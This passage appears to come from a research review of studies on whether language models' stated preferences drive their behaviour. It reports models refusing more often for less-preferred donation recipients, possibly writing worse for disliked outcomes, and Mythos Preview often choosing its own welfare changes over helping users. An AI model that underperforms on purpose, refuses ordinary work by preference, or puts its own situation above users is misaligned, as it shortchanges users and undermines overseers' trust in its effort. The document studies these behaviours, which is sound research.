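| Trade-offs | What it gives up for a high-scoring outcome | If the sacrifice is hypothetical, this is one more comparison |

### Other choices

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate how much they liked 100 weekend activities, from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user asked the same models to pick one of two activities completely at random. The ratings still predicted the picks, with correlations of 0.81 for GPT-5.5 and 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.7. When the models had a coin-flip tool, both correlations fell to about zero.

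The models may have been picking what they thought was best for the user, so Betley and colleagues also collected ratings of how good each activity was for the user. For Claude Opus 4.7, liking predicted the picks after they controlled for user welfare (a partial correlation of 0.44), while welfare added almost nothing after they controlled for liking (0.08). For Opus 4.8, welfare was the stronger predictor (0.35, compared with 0.14 for liking).

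The link may be weaker for choices between tasks. In an assessment included in Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, the outside organisation Eleos AI Research found that the model's stated task preferences were largely consistent but only weakly predicted its choices among non-harmful tasks. Looking only at non-harmful tasks narrows the range of preferences, which alone would weaken the relation somewhat.

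### Advice and refusals

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models at the UK AI Security Institute. They computed Elo scores from every pairing of 72 entities a user might donate to. In separate queries, they then asked each model which of two entities a user should donate to, and computed a second set of scores from this advice.

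The rank correlation between the two sets was between 0.94 and 0.98 in all five models. This is higher than the correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 between the preference scores and rankings that the models wrote out directly, even though both of those measure preference. The advice question is probably so similar to the preference question that it mostly measures the same thing. When the models instead divided $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

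Refusals are less similar to the pairwise judgements used to derive the scores. Slama and colleagues repeated the donation question without the prompting techniques they had used to prevent refusals, and counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the pair included less-preferred entities, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing. They called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 51% to 61% for the least-preferred quarter. However, controversy could both lower an entity's score and trigger refusals, even if the score itself had no influence.

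The results were much less consistent when the models had to perform a task. Slama and colleagues gave them reading-comprehension questions from the BoolQ benchmark and said that correct answers would help the user win money for a named entity. Two models were more accurate for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no significant relation. The rank correlation reached 0.64 in one model, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between the least- and most-preferred entities, which is too small a difference to matter to a user.

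On two benchmarks of longer tasks, GAIA and Cybench, no model did significantly better for its five favourite entities than for its five least favourite. These tests could have detected only large effects, not one as small as the effect on BoolQ. If half the runs succeed and all are independent, the margin of error on the difference between groups is roughly four percentage points for GAIA, with 1,325 runs per group, and seven for Cybench, with 400.

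### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman designed their experiment to test effort directly. Seven models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The procedure was:

1. Take one outcome from the top third of a model's scores and another from the bottom third of the same set, such as two policies.
2. Give the model the same writing task twice, as an entry in a competition. One prompt says that a sponsor will fund the first outcome if the text wins, and the other names the second outcome.
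3. Show both texts to three judge models, in both orders, without the sentence about the sponsor.
4. Count how often the judges prefer the text written for the high-scoring outcome, leaving out ties.

The judges preferred that text 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Task averages ranged from 47.9% for translation to 53.8% for grant abstracts, and all their intervals included 50%.

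The overall average is better evidence than the number of the 28 combinations that showed an effect. Only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs produced a verdict, or about 138 per combination. With the correction for 28 tests, a typical combination would have needed to win about 64% of its verdicts to count as an effect, so the count could have missed moderate effects in single models.

A result near 50% would mean little if the models couldn't vary their quality or the judges couldn't notice. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran several other comparisons with the same tasks and judges:

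| First version compared with second | First version preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring outcome, low-scoring outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Direct call for maximum effort, no such call | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |
| High-scoring outcome, funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7% to 51.4% |

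The call for effort had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. In log-odds, the upper end of the interval for the effect of high-scoring outcomes is only about an eighth of the average effect of the call for effort. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect of the scores, but not a small one.

The last row shows that the models could have written better essays than they did with the hospital prompt. The call for effort easily beat that prompt, but high-scoring outcomes did not improve on it. Larger gaps between the two scores did not reliably increase the effect, and the result was similar when the models could reason before writing.

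Of the controls, only the harmful outcomes, which included funding for bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, test whether a stated consequence changes the writing. The call for effort and the "world-class" role are instructions about how to write, so they show that the model can follow such instructions and that the judges notice the difference. The harmful outcomes made the writing worse, so the sentence about the sponsor affected the models' writing. But this may be a mild form of refusal learned in safety training, which would not require the model to compare one outcome with another.

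Weak evidence suggests that low scores can have a similar effect. In the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps, the text for the high-scoring outcome won 57.3% of verdicts. In *do llms have desires*, a post about the experiment, Ackerman says this came entirely from the policies and appears to reflect worse writing for disliked policies, not better writing for favourites. By a rough calculation, at least one of ten such groups would be this far from 50% by chance about 4% of the time, so the result needs repeating on new pairs. It would make sense for only the policies to show this effect, since even the lowest-scoring outcomes in the other three sets were harmless, such as saving one cockroach, and gave the models little reason to hold back.

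The post also explains why the main experiment used writing. A strong call for effort didn't improve scores on three standard benchmarks of science, mathematics and programming, apparently because the models were already doing their best. If direct instructions couldn't raise those scores, preferences were unlikely to, so the other null results that Zhou and Ackerman report on standard benchmarks are uninformative. The same may be true of the BoolQ, GAIA and Cybench results.

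### Persistence and reported motivation

Effort can also be measured by how long a model keeps trying. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to send bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. They separately asked how much each model would like a donation to that recipient. The correlation between these answers and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

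This is some evidence that preferences affect effort, but the estimate is imprecise. With about 15 recipients, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.8. Betley and colleagues also measured liking with direct ratings instead of pairwise scores. They left out complete refusals, but some recipients were political organisations, and a model that tried twice and then gave up may have been partly refusing to send the money.

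In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o, how motivated they were to do various tasks. Given two tasks, models tended to carry out the one they had rated higher. The ratings also correlated at 0.33 to 0.41 with a judge model's ratings of overall performance.

However, these correlations compare different tasks. A model may report low motivation for counting to a billion and also do it badly because no reply could be long enough. Ackerman suggests in a reply under his post that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. His experiment with Zhou avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

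Nahum and colleagues also added sentences to the same task. Sentences calling the task meaningless reliably lowered effort and performance, while promises of money and other encouragement had mixed effects. Like the results for harmful outcomes, this suggests that it is easier to worsen a model's work than to improve it by giving the model a reason to do well.

### Trading welfare against helpfulness

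A trade-off shows how much a preference matters relative to something else. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Tagliabue and Dung had models choose between letters with different contents and used coins as an incentive. They acknowledge that some choices may have reflected only the number of coins, with no real conflict between coins and content.

Anthropic's researchers used trade-offs to compare Claude Mythos Preview's wishes about its own situation with the values they had trained it to hold. They collected changes that the model had suggested for its own welfare, then asked it to choose between having Anthropic make one of these changes and having Claude help a user or prevent harm.

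Mythos Preview chose the welfare change over minor help, such as saving a user several hours, 83% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 80% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 45% of the time. When the alternative was avoiding a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insulting message, Mythos Preview chose the welfare change 12% of the time. Of the later models, Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as more willing to give up helpfulness for welfare changes, and Claude Mythos 5 as somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness first.

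The percentages depend heavily on the framing. Mythos Preview chose the welfare change over minor help only 59% of the time when the question didn't mention Anthropic's welfare team. Mentioning the team raised the figure, and a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare raised it further. The system card gives both 83% and 91% for the welfare-team version, but the pattern for the other models suggests that 83% is the figure for that version and 91% is the figure for the version with the note. Within a framing, however, the model's answers to reworded and reordered versions of a question differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time.

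In the two main results, the model chose welfare changes over minor help 83% of the time, and avoiding minor harm over welfare changes 88% of the time. If a single scale fits these choices, the model should choose avoiding minor harm over minor help about 97% of the time. This prediction is approximate because both figures are averages over many situations, but Anthropic could check it with a few hundred more questions.

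Such a check would still only compare one set of answers with another. Mythos Preview lost nothing when it chose a welfare change, and no user waited longer because of that choice. The trade-offs show how the model ranks its own welfare against other values, but not whether it would help a user less in order to improve its own situation.

### Evaluation without motivation, or the wrong test?

One reading of these results is that pairwise scores measure how the model evaluates outcomes but not what motivates its behaviour. The model has learned which outcomes people consider better, or has picked up associations that favour some groups over others, and it draws on these when asked to compare. This explains why the scores predict advice so well, since giving advice also involves comparison, and why they don't affect an essay on an unrelated topic. Zhou and Ackerman favour this reading.

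Alternatively, writing quality may be a poor measure of motivation. Developers train models to write well regardless of who asks or why, and this training may outweigh weaker preferences. Slama and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain their small effects. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic, which may have discouraged them from considering the outcome.

A model may also not believe that its essay will save 1,000 lives. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the writing, and that the models accepted the scenario in their written reasoning far more often than they doubted it. The first reply doesn't settle the question, because a model trained to avoid harm might hold back even if it thought the scenario was probably invented.

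The evidence so far favours the first reading for writing tasks, but the bitcoin experiment is a reason not to extend it to all behaviour. A test could separate the two readings by using the same model, outcomes and pairwise scores for two kinds of effort. The model would write a text, as before, and would also decide how long to continue with a task that has no obvious stopping point, such as retrying a failing tool or searching for further errors in a document. All the outcomes should be harmless, so that refusals can't produce the effect.

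If the scores predicted persistence but not writing quality, writing quality would be a poor test of motivation. If they predicted neither, the scores would probably measure evaluation alone, provided that both tests can detect motivation when it exists. Researchers could check whether they can by training a copy of the model to work harder for one arbitrary outcome, using tasks that appear in neither test. If the copy persisted longer for that outcome but wrote no better for it, the writing test would be insensitive to motivation, and the 51.2% would be little evidence of whether the original model had any.
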